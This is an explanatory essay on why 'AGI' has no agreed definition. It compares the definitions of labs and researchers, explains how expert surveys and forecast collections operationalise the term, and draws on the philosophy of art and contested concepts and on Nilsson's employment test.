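# Why "AGI" Has No Agreed Definition, and How Expert Surveys and Forecasts Define It Instead

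## What people mean by AGI, and what an expert survey asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with roughly a person's breadth of mental ability, rather than a program that only plays chess or only translates text. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build one. *AGI*, a short briefing from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but warns that definitions vary between sources.

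What people meant by AGI varied so much in 2026 that they could not agree on whether it exists. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September that AGI had arrived, his second such announcement of the year according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI said the same month that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with its new model Astra, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that AGI was five to ten years off. He moved to "about 2030" within months, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus preferred the slower estimate and expects no AGI this decade (*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026). In a large survey that the research group AI Impacts published in September, AI researchers gave a closely related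 milestone a 50% chance by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

### Where the word came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology and international security. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) reprints his definition alongside more than a dozen others. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take over in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples are running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He cared whether the machines could replace people, regardless of whether they were conscious or worked like a brain.

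Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and colleagues arrived at the same phrase independently around 2002, when Goertzel wanted a title for a book and a name for a small research community. A newsletter history, jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, credits them with coining it, which overlooks Gubrud. They wanted a contrast with "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do one thing. The famous example at the time was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. Goertzel remembers that people who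 talked about real thinking machines in the 1990s were treated as cranks.

Goertzel's early definition has little in common with Gubrud's, which requires a machine to do the job. Goertzel wanted a system to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and to be able to learn to solve problems it had no information about when it was built. People still use "AGI" for both ideas.

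The term then became part of company missions. Legg co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI wrote AGI into its 2018 charter, defining it in terms of economically valuable work. Common definitions also mostly stopped requiring physical abilities. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test, often credited to Apple's Steve Wozniak, required a machine to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Mitchell thinks definitions lost this physical element because robots stayed clumsy while software improved. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes a narrowing from any task a human can do, to any task a human can do at a computer, to most of the economically valuable tasks among those. The article dates the term to the mid-20th century, but only the ambition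 is that old. The phrase appeared about forty years later.

### Five definitions side by side

The table compares five definitions in current use. Hassabis gave his in the January interview that Marcus transcribes. The definition from François Chollet, who designs puzzle tests for AI, follows the wording that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collected. The last is from an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, which the Romanian site Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

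| Definition | Compared with people | How much it must do | Physical work | Performance or learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Better | Most economically valuable work | Not excluded | Performance |
| METR | As good as an expert | The vast majority of non-physical work, including months-long projects | Excluded | Performance |
| Demis Hassabis | As good as the greatest scientists and artists | Every human cognitive capability | Included | Performance |
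| François Chollet | No level stated | New problems that nobody designed or trained it for | Not mentioned | Learning |
| Cybernews poll | At least as good as a well-trained person | A wide range of intellectual tasks | Excluded | Performance, including on tasks outside its original training |

The most important difference between definitions is probably whether they say "most" or "all". A system that is very bad at many things can still meet a definition that says "most", but lacking a single ability is enough to fail one that says "all". Hassabis explicitly requires the hardest abilities. He wants a machine that could come up with something like general relativity or found a new genre of art, and he does not count solving existing mathematical problems, however many, as a substitute. He also requires the bodily skill of elite athletes. A system that did every office job in the world would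 therefore meet METR's definition but not his.

Physical work matters for a similar reason. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in February 2026 that AGI was still years away, partly because no robot can do what a cat can do, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. This is a serious objection only if the definition of AGI includes physical work as well as desk work.

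A system can also perform well without learning efficiently. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet. His objection is to how a system acquires its skill, so better performance would not resolve it.

Some people define AGI by generality alone, whatever the level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is narrow even though it is superhuman at arithmetic, while the first large language models (the systems behind chatbots) were general despite being barely articulate. On that view AGI arrived some years ago, as he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

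The dispute over AGI may not be entirely about definitions. Cybernews gave all its respondents the same definition, and 22.3% replied that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, 3.9% thought it impossible, and about 30% gave some other answer. The phrases "a wide range" and "well-trained" in the definition are open to interpretation, so respondents may have read them differently, but they may instead have disagreed about what AI can do.

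### Why a question about dates needs an operational definition

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a scientific concept means no more than the set of operations someone would use to check it. "Length", for example, means what you get by laying a measuring rod along an object and counting. Nobody can lay rods out to a star, so astronomers use light instead, and Bridgman accepted that their "length" is strictly a second concept that happens to agree with the first where both methods apply. Few philosophers now defend his rule as a general theory of meaning, but a looser version is still ordinary good practice. Under this version, an operational definition states what an observer should look for before applying a word.

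A forecast of AGI needs a stated condition for its arrival, though a conversation about the nature of intelligence may not. Let $T$ be the first moment at which that condition holds. A forecast is then a curve $F(t)$, the forecaster's probability that $T$ comes no later than year $t$, and the median forecast is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. For a group, "median forecast" usually means the median of the respondents' 50% years. Without a stated condition, $T$ is undefined and nobody can score the forecast as right or wrong. Each condition has its own curve. If one condition is stricter, so that any machine meeting it also meets the other, a consistent forecaster cannot give the stricter one an earlier median. The size of the gap between the two medians is an open question, and it could be months or decades.

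A median forecast is also easy to misread. A forecaster whose median is 2035 puts half of the probability on later years or on never, so they would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2036.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly avoid the term AGI for this reason and ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The last instruction separates what machines could do from what employers use them for, which might lag by many years.

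That definition is a big improvement on "human-level AI", but it is only partly operational. It describes a state of the world but not how to check for it, and no one could test every task. The survey's conditions also get lost when others summarize them. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the survey's companion question, about the automation of every occupation, requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, using the same wording in both questions.

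### How an expert survey works

AI Impacts has run its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the organisers wrote to every recent author whose address they could find from six leading AI publication venues (five conferences and a journal), rather than picking experts by reputation. They contacted around 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered, about 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes two precautions against hearing only from people with strong views. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and the organisers paid respondents around $50 each. Before the survey, the team had test subjects talk through the questions aloud to check how they understood the wording.

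No respondent sees the whole survey. The organisers show most questions to a random 5% to 50% of the sample, which lets them ask more questions and compare different wordings on similar groups. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. Half of the survey's respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a year for each. The other half saw three time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each.

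Either way, each person provides three points on a curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three; this is a standard family of curves for waiting times. They then averaged the curves year by year,

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. For the 2023 survey that year was 2047.

The 2047 date is the year when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's forecast. Suppose three people put the probability of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 50% and 4%. The middle respondent's median forecast is 2040, but the three probabilities average 48%, so the group's date is later. A single respondent with a very high or very low probability can shift the average a long way.

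Choices like this can move the headline date by decades. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the same 2023 answers, using the median of the probabilities instead of the mean, allowing more flexible curves, and pooling the HLMI question with the one about occupations. The 50% year moved from 2047 to 2073, and the 20% year from 2031 to 2048. Because the analysis changed several things at once, the 26-year difference does not measure the effect of any one of them. Pooling the questions also partly changes which event the date refers to.

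Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting, and AI Impacts treats the numbers as rough estimates. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and they expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date. In the 2024 round, 19,874 invitations led to 1,580 usable responses. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey recruits from. The bigger problem with that round is probably its age. The respondents answered in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026, so the 2042 date reflects what researchers thought before they had seen any of the models of 2025 and 2026.

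### A survey and a collection of forecasts

Many charts of "AGI timelines" do not come from surveys at all. Someone gathers forecasts that various people have already published and plots them together. A good example is FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), from a company that sells AI-assisted forecasting. It tracks well-known forecasters over several years under a single definition of AGI:

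> "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans"

In terms of the table above, this definition requires machines to outperform people, not just match them, at most work. It excludes physical work and sets no condition on how a system learned its skills.

A collection of forecasts has some advantages over a survey. The forecasters have often spent years on the question, and readers can look up their reasoning, while a survey respondent spends about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire. But the compiler chooses whom to include, so the middle forecast doesn't represent a wider population, and there is no response rate to check. The forecasts also come from different months.

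The most important difference is when the shared definition is applied. In a survey, everyone who gets the question reads the same definition before naming a year. A collection gathers answers people have already given to their own questions, and the compiler then decides whether each question was close enough to the shared one. FutureSearch concedes that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of its forecasters. Its chart includes Hassabis, whose January definition covered physical skill as well as every human cognitive capability.

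## AGI as a vague word like art or love

After FutureSearch admitted that its definition of AGI was a stretch for some forecasters, readers on Hacker News argued about the word itself in May 2026. One commenter quoted the admission and compared "AGI" to "art" or "love", saying that everyone knows what people mean by it but no one can define it in a way that everyone accepts.

That remark contains a serious defence of the word, because people use plenty of words well without being able to define them. A couple can know they love each other, and a museum can hire someone to look after its art, even if none of them could define love or art in a way that covers every case. They only need to agree on the clear cases, and AGI has some. A pocket calculator isn't AGI, and almost anyone would say a machine was AGI if it outdid the best people at everything, including physical work, and learned new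 skills as readily as they do.

Another commenter thought even this conceded too much. They replied that AGI can do everything better than humans, from writing a novel to fixing a pipe, and that we clearly don't have it. The first commenter agreed that its absence was easy to spot, but asked what exactly would "flip the switch". The list of tasks had included seducing someone, without specifying how often that would have to work or on whom. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, a post from around the launch of that model in August 2025, is equally sure that the AI of the day was not AGI, but offers even less of a definition. Its author did not know why it fell short. Memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight all seemed to be missing, but all were debatable.

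People often judge whether something is art without having a criterion, and judging that way isn't obviously irrational. But it only helps while the judgements agree, and researchers disagree about AGI. By October 2026, more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that it already existed.

### Four ways to be hard to define

"Hard to define" can mean at least four things, and they call for different remedies.

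A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no further fact would settle. Infatuation can turn into love over several months, and even someone who knew everything about the couple couldn't name the day it happened. Similarly, if machines go from doing 60% of office tasks to 75% and then 90%, at some stage they can do "the vast majority", but no single percentage marks the change. This is a mild problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* (2007) says that most classes outside mathematics are vague, and that leaving room for borderline cases counts in a definition's favour. For a forecaster, vagueness makes the arrival date less precise, by an amount that depends on the speed of progress. If machines pass through the whole borderline zone in 18 months, two people who draw the line at different points within it will disagree by 18 months at most. If progress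 is slow, they could disagree by decades.

A word is ambiguous when it has several senses. "This is a work of art" can classify an object or praise it, and Mag Uidhir and Magnus (2011) argue that there are several concepts of art rather than one. For AGI, *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-like intelligence (thinking by processes comparable to ours) from human-level intelligence (thinking as well as we do, by whatever means). Both senses turned up in the thread, where one commenter insisted that AGI had always meant something that thinks like a human, though not necessarily better. A machine that passed every exam by methods entirely unlike ours would satisfy only the human-level sense. Resolving the ambiguity would take separate terms for the two senses rather than more test results.

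The senses of an ambiguous word can be related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "bank," which names river banks and savings banks by accident, with "healthy," which describes both a man and the diet that keeps him healthy. "AGI" looks more like "healthy." Many people care whether a machine can learn new things because such a machine could take on new work, though the two abilities could arrive years apart.

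Family resemblance is a separate problem. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic games have in common. He found overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family, but no feature that all games share. Some games aren't amusing, for example, and some have no winner.

Berys Gaut developed this idea into a "cluster" account of art. He lists ten properties that count towards something being art, including beauty, expression of emotion, intellectual challenge, a high degree of skill, membership of an established art form and the maker's intention to produce art. As Longworth and Scarantino (2010) explain in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, an object with all ten properties is art and an object with none is not, but no single property is necessary and some combinations of fewer than ten are enough. Gaut thinks ancient Egyptian art counts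 because it is beautiful, skilful, expressive and complex, even though it shows no concern for individuality, does not challenge the intellect and was not made with the intention of producing art.

Ten properties allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. No property is necessary, so any nine must be enough, which settles ten combinations. The full set and the empty set are also settled. People have to judge the remaining 1,012 case by case, and Gaut expects some of those to have no definite answer.

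A similar list for AGI might include conversing, planning, remembering, learning from a few examples, working for weeks without help, inventing things, and controlling a body. Many people would call a system AGI if it could do everything on this list except control a body, and many might say the same of a robot that could do everything except invent things.

Aaron Meskin found a flaw in Gaut's logic. Add "made on a Thursday" to the ten properties, and the longer list still meets all of Gaut's conditions, so being made on a Thursday would count towards being art. Longworth and Scarantino repair this by using only minimally sufficient sets, meaning sets of properties that are enough together but would not be enough if any member were missing. Art is then whatever has at least one such set:

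$$\text{Art} \leftrightarrow S_1 \lor S_2 \lor \dots \lor S_n$$

This is a definition after all, just one with a lot of "or" in it. Applied to AGI, it has a consequence for dates. If $T_i$ is the time at which some system first has the set $S_i$, then AGI arrives at

$$T = \min(T_1, \dots, T_n).$$

If AGI is a cluster concept, meeting any one of the listed sets of properties is enough, so a consistent forecaster's median date for AGI can't be later than their median for any of those sets. If AGI requires every property at once, it can't arrive before the last of the sets is met. Two people who agree on which properties matter could therefore give dates that are decades apart.

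*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes the last kind of difficulty. Gallie imagines a bowling championship with no points and no judges, in which one team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. The champions are whoever plays the game best, and each team's supporters claim the title for their own side while knowing that the others disagree. Pointing out that the teams have different styles doesn't settle the argument, because the supporters disagree about which style is the right way to play. One of Gallie's real examples is art, whose essence critics have placed in the finished work, the audience's response, the artist's aim, or the tradition behind it. The dispute over AGI between OpenAI's charter, which uses valuable work as the criterion, and Chollet, who uses the ability to handle new problems, may be of this kind. If each side had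 its own word, they would still argue about which of the two should be the field's goal.

### Would any definition stay finished?

In *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics* (1956), the philosopher Morris Weitz argued that no complete list of necessary and sufficient conditions could define art, even in principle, because artists keep producing new cases that existing definitions don't settle. He called a concept "open" if we can imagine a case that would make us decide whether to extend the concept to cover it or to close the concept and invent another word. For example, a new book may have characters and dialogue but no regular order of events, or it may contain real newspaper reports. Critics who ask whether *Finnegans Wake* is a novel are deciding whether it is similar enough to the books they already call novels, rather than looking for a fact they have missed.

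AI companies also keep producing systems unlike any before them. One commenter in the thread expected machines to end up in "a weird place in between", clearly superhuman at some things but nowhere near able to do everything. On Weitz's view, people will have to decide whether to call such a system AGI, just as they decide whether to call a collage a painting, and they may disagree.

Weitz saw value even in the failed definitions of art. Clive Bell and Roger Fry held that art is "significant form", a certain arrangement of lines, colours and shapes. Weitz rejected this as a definition but valued it as a recommendation to look at the painting itself, for people who were preoccupied with what it depicts. One can also read Chollet's definition as advice, in his case to look at how a system learns at a time when most people were looking at its scores.

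Weitz's argument that art cannot be defined is weaker than his description of how people handle new cases. Longworth and Scarantino point out that past failures to define art are only inductive evidence that nobody can. Philosophers have had just as much trouble defining knowledge and causation, which have no special connection with novelty. Some art, such as prehistoric art, also repeats an existing style on purpose. A definition can also mention novelty, as Chollet's definition of AGI does by leaving the tasks open but requiring them to be new. So being unable to list tomorrow's tasks does not by itself make AGI indefinable. According to *Weitz's Legacy* (2015), making room for openness became something of a requirement for later theories of art.

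The best-known of those theories came from George Dickie. It followed a suggestion by Maurice Mandelbaum that Weitz had overlooked an artwork's relations to its social and historical setting. Marcel Duchamp exhibited an ordinary snow shovel, and nobody could tell by looking at it why it was art when an identical shovel in a shed was not. In 1974 Dickie proposed an institutional definition, in which a work of art is an artefact on which someone acting for the "artworld" has conferred the status of candidate for appreciation. By 1984 he had dropped the requirement that someone confer this status, and defined a work of art as an artefact of a kind that people create to present to an artworld public. He defined "artist", "public" and "artworld" partly in terms of one another.

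Critics objected that this was circular, that people can make art outside any institution, and that the artworld can be wrong. *Dickie's Institutional Theory and the "Openness" of the Concept of Art* (Erler 2006) traces the later theory's main flaws to how much of Weitz's openness Dickie had absorbed. Richard Wollheim argued that if the artworld has good reasons for conferring the status of art, then we can define art by those reasons and the conferring is redundant. If it has no reasons, he argued, it is hard to see why anyone should care about the status. *Solving Wollheim's Dilemma* (Fokt) tries to answer this objection.

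An institutional theory of AGI would define AGI as whatever the AI industry accepts as AGI. This works less well than Dickie's theory, because the industry has nothing like an artworld whose verdicts people generally accept. Huang has announced AGI twice without settling the matter. The closest thing to an accepted verdict is probably a contract. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite December 2024 reporting on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Two companies can define a word however they like for their own purposes, but their agreement gives outsiders no reason to think that a system capable of generating those profits has any particular mental ability.

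### Where the comparison with art fails

Like art, AGI has clear cases and a disputed border. To count as an essentially contested concept, it would also have to meet seven conditions that Gallie laid down. The art column follows Gallie, and the AGI column applies his conditions to the definitions now in use.

| Condition | Art | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The word credits someone with a valued achievement | Mainly | Often, though a forecaster can use it neutrally |
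| The achievement has many parts | Yes | Yes: breadth, skill, learning, independence |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes: the work, the audience, the artist, the tradition | Yes: economic output, range of abilities, speed of learning |
| The achievement can change in ways nobody can predict | Yes | Yes |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use | Yes | Usually |
| All sides acknowledge a common exemplar | Only indirectly | Doubtful |
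| The rivalry helps to sustain or improve the achievement | Arguably | Unclear |

The exemplar is the most important condition here. Gallie added it because the first five conditions do not separate a contested concept from a confused one, where people use one word for two things and only think they disagree. Gallie's bowling teams are rivals because they all learned the game from the same admired original team. Without that shared origin, they might be playing different games. Bowker (2026) writes in *When I say … essentially contested concept* that the disputants must share a common ancestor that each claims to represent truly. Gallie admitted that art meets this condition only loosely because it has many independent traditions.

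For AGI the obvious exemplar is the human mind. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to using it as a standard because people differ enormously in upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare a machine with "a human". A commenter in the thread raised the same objection by asking, "Which humans?" This is a problem for measurement, but probably not for Gallie, who accepted the long and vague tradition of democratic revolts as the exemplar for democracy.

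A bigger difficulty is that people use the human mind for different purposes. Those who want a machine that thinks as we do use it as a model to follow, while those who care about jobs use it as a level of performance to beat. A machine could beat it without resembling it, just as engineers rate engines in horsepower without trying to build a horse. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) finds that AGI has several of the features on Gallie's list but leaves open whether the rival camps share an exemplar. If they don't, part of the dispute is ordinary confusion, and people could end that part by saying which thing they mean.

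Aguilera Briones also used five families of definition to test the sample claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim was supported only under the family that measures task performance. It was not supported under three others, and the result for the economic family was inconclusive because evidence about machines replacing workers was lacking. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally is weak evidence. Still, the result counts against the idea that everyone knows what "AGI" means. People who agree about the extreme cases can be measuring different things in the cases between them, which include the systems of the 2020s.

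People also need a more precise definition of "AGI" than of "art". They can disagree about whether the snow shovel is art without having to settle the question. But people try to forecast when AGI will arrive, and at least one contract has reportedly depended on it. For these uses, borderline cases matter more than clear ones.

Gallie distinguished between using a word to appraise and using it to predict. When we call someone a good poet, we are judging the poems they have written, not predicting the next one. He thought scientific concepts become clearer as people get better at predicting with them, whereas words of appraisal become clearer through the history of how people came to use them. AGI is often a word of praise, but forecasters use it to predict. The comparison with art and love shows that people can talk sensibly about AGI without a definition, but it doesn't show that they can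 predict when AGI will arrive.

### Replacing a vague word for a purpose

Rudolf Carnap had a method for making a vague word precise without discovering what it really means. He called it explication and described it in 1950 as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The old concept is the explicandum and its replacement is the explicatum. One of Carnap's examples was "fish", which people once used for more or less any animal that lives in water. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales because the new concept was far more useful for stating general truths about animals, not because they had found the old usage to be false.

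Even Weitz, who considered "tragedy" an open concept because someone may write a new kind of tragedy tomorrow, considered "surviving Greek tragedy" closed because the set of plays is fixed. He accepted such boundaries when critics drew them for a special purpose, and objected only when critics mistook the narrower definition for the true meaning of the wider word.

Carnap judged an explication by four standards. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it for the purpose at hand, though he permitted considerable differences. It should be exact, with stated rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning it helps people formulate general statements such as scientific laws. It should also be simple, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity only decides between candidates that meet the other three.

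The reported $100 billion clause is simple and much more exact than "human-level", but it has little similarity to what most people mean by AGI. A company could earn the money from a very good narrow product, or build a machine with every human ability and earn nothing by giving it away. The clause may be acceptable in a contract for dividing profits, but it would be a poor guide to what machines can do.

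The tracker definition does better on similarity, at least for people who, like Gubrud, care about what machines could take over. It drops physical work and learning, which Carnap's standards allow if the purpose is to forecast the automation of desk jobs. It could also be fruitful. Employers have a reason to use machines that are better, faster and cheaper than their staff, so this condition should help predict changes in employment and wages. Exactness is its weak point, and commenters in the thread objected to the word "most" and to the inclusion of cost.

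Aguilera Briones calls AGI a defective concept in Carnap's sense and asks what a replacement would have to do, rather than what the word really means. The answer depends on who needs the replacement. Someone planning to retrain office workers has good reason to define AGI by labour, while someone studying how minds cope with the unfamiliar has good reason to define it by learning. These definitions describe different events, so a forecast of one can't be used as a forecast of the other.

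## Defining AGI by the work it could take over

A labour definition counts machines as AGI once they could do some stated share of the work people are paid to do. Much of its appeal is that it avoids arguments about minds. People can judge whether a machine processes invoices as well as a clerk does without deciding whether it understands them. The clerk's performance is also a definite standard, whereas "human-level intelligence" leaves open which human and at what. And many people care about AGI mainly because of what it might do to their jobs. According to amistrongeryet, in *Beyond the Turing Test*, the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job", rather than whether it can think.

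### Nilsson's employment test

Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people, but the best-known version of the idea comes from Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), he asked whether machines that could reason, judge and perceive would cause unemployment. In 2005 he used employment to define human-level AI, arguing that achieving it would necessarily mean machines could do most of the tasks that people perform for pay.

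Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. To pass the employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the passage with his sample of jobs, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. The sample came from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs according to Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and answered by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

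As MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit) pointed out in 2013, Nilsson asked only whether machines were able to do people's jobs, not whether employers had replaced anyone. One reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. AI Impacts later made the same distinction between feasibility and adoption in its surveys.

MIRI adopted the employment test as its working definition of AGI and ranked it as harder than fooling judges in a half-hour conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, or earning a university degree. To make the test more precise, it suggested a fixed list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each. It admitted that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass them all. A more serious problem is that the exams were designed for people. The computer scientist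 Ernest Davis warns in a chapter for the OECD that tests meant to tell people apart can mislead when a machine takes them. For example, a driving test can be short because the examiner assumes that every candidate can recognise a child in a Halloween costume, but a machine might pass without being able to do so.

Researchers who worked directly on AGI also used Nilsson's idea. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, thought human intelligence was too varied to measure comprehensively and in fine detail, so they settled on Nilsson's statement as the best "pragmatic, high-level goal" they could agree on. Their co-authors included Goertzel, whose own early definition was about learning, and Joscha Bach, who now objects to how much data AI systems need. Their agreement is less surprising given that Nilsson wanted general-purpose,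 "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose machine for each one.

People who quote only the test tend to lose this condition, and the logic suffers. Nilsson's argument goes from intelligence to work. If $H$ stands for "human-level AI exists" and $J$ for "machines can do most paid tasks", he claimed that

$$H \rightarrow J.$$

Using employment as a test of intelligence requires the converse, $J \rightarrow H$, which doesn't follow. Someone could in principle build 1,500 narrow programs, one for each job on the list, none of which could learn another job. MIRI itself denied that a "Kludge AI" made by bundling the best narrow programs would have general intelligence, because it might not be able to transfer what it learned in one field to another.

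Machines have reached goals by unexpected routes before. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, but the chess programs that beat the best players decades later could do nothing else. MIRI gives Google's driverless car as another example, since it relied on very precise road maps rather than anything like general intelligence. Any one job might have a shortcut like this, but it is much less likely that 1,500 jobs all do, which is probably the best reason for a long list. If engineers did find a shortcut for every job, the effect on paid work would be much the same as if they had built a general mind.

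### OpenAI's charter

The most influential labour definition is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI published the charter in April 2018, according to The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018).

The charter's definition is stricter than Nilsson's test in some ways. The machines have to outperform people, whereas Nilsson asked only for acceptable work, and "highly autonomous" seems to exclude a tool that needs someone directing it all day. The definition is looser in other ways. The plural "systems" allows a collection of specialised machines to qualify, even if none of them is educable. The charter also doesn't mention cost, so a system that outperformed lawyers but charged ten times as much would still count. It doesn't list the work to be considered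 or set a date for drawing up that list.

One of the promises in OpenAI's charter depends on its definition of AGI. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter says that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply that trigger, someone has to forecast whether the project will soon build AGI, which the charter defines in eleven words.

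OpenAI has not always used those words. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles for the company. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they give AGI less weight than the charter did.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise the charter's definition as a goal for research. They think prioritising economic value is hard to justify on engineering or social grounds, and reduces complicated questions about what is worth building to a single economic measure. A laboratory that took the definition literally would have little reason to work on problems that nobody pays to solve. This is a fair criticism of a goal, but it has little bearing on the definition's use in forecasting, because a forecaster can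 ask when machines will outperform people at most valuable work without wanting it to happen.

### A survey that avoided the word AGI

Labour definitions became standard in expert surveys partly because other wordings annoyed the experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran from the University of Oxford in 2012 and 2013. They needed a name for machines that could do roughly what people can, but they found "human-level intelligence" elusive and likely to provoke resistance, and they doubted that intelligence could be measured on a single scale. They also wanted to avoid terms already in use, including "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", because respondents would associate the survey with particular groups and opinions. At the time, only a small minority of researchers called their work AGI.

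Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it by behaviour. A machine would qualify if it could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was, but Müller and Bostrom eventually persuaded them to answer.

They sent the questionnaire to four groups and asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. The table gives the median answers.

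| Group | Invited | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
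| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 matches that of the AGI conference participants, who gave 42% of the responses and most of whom were already committed to pursuing AGI. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, so the abstract's "around 2040-2050" is a better summary than 2040. The 170 responses may also include a few people twice, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups in both. They left "never" answers out of the medians. This makes little difference at the 50% level, where 4.1% chose "never", but 16.5% chose it at the 90% level, so including those answers would probably push that median beyond 2075.

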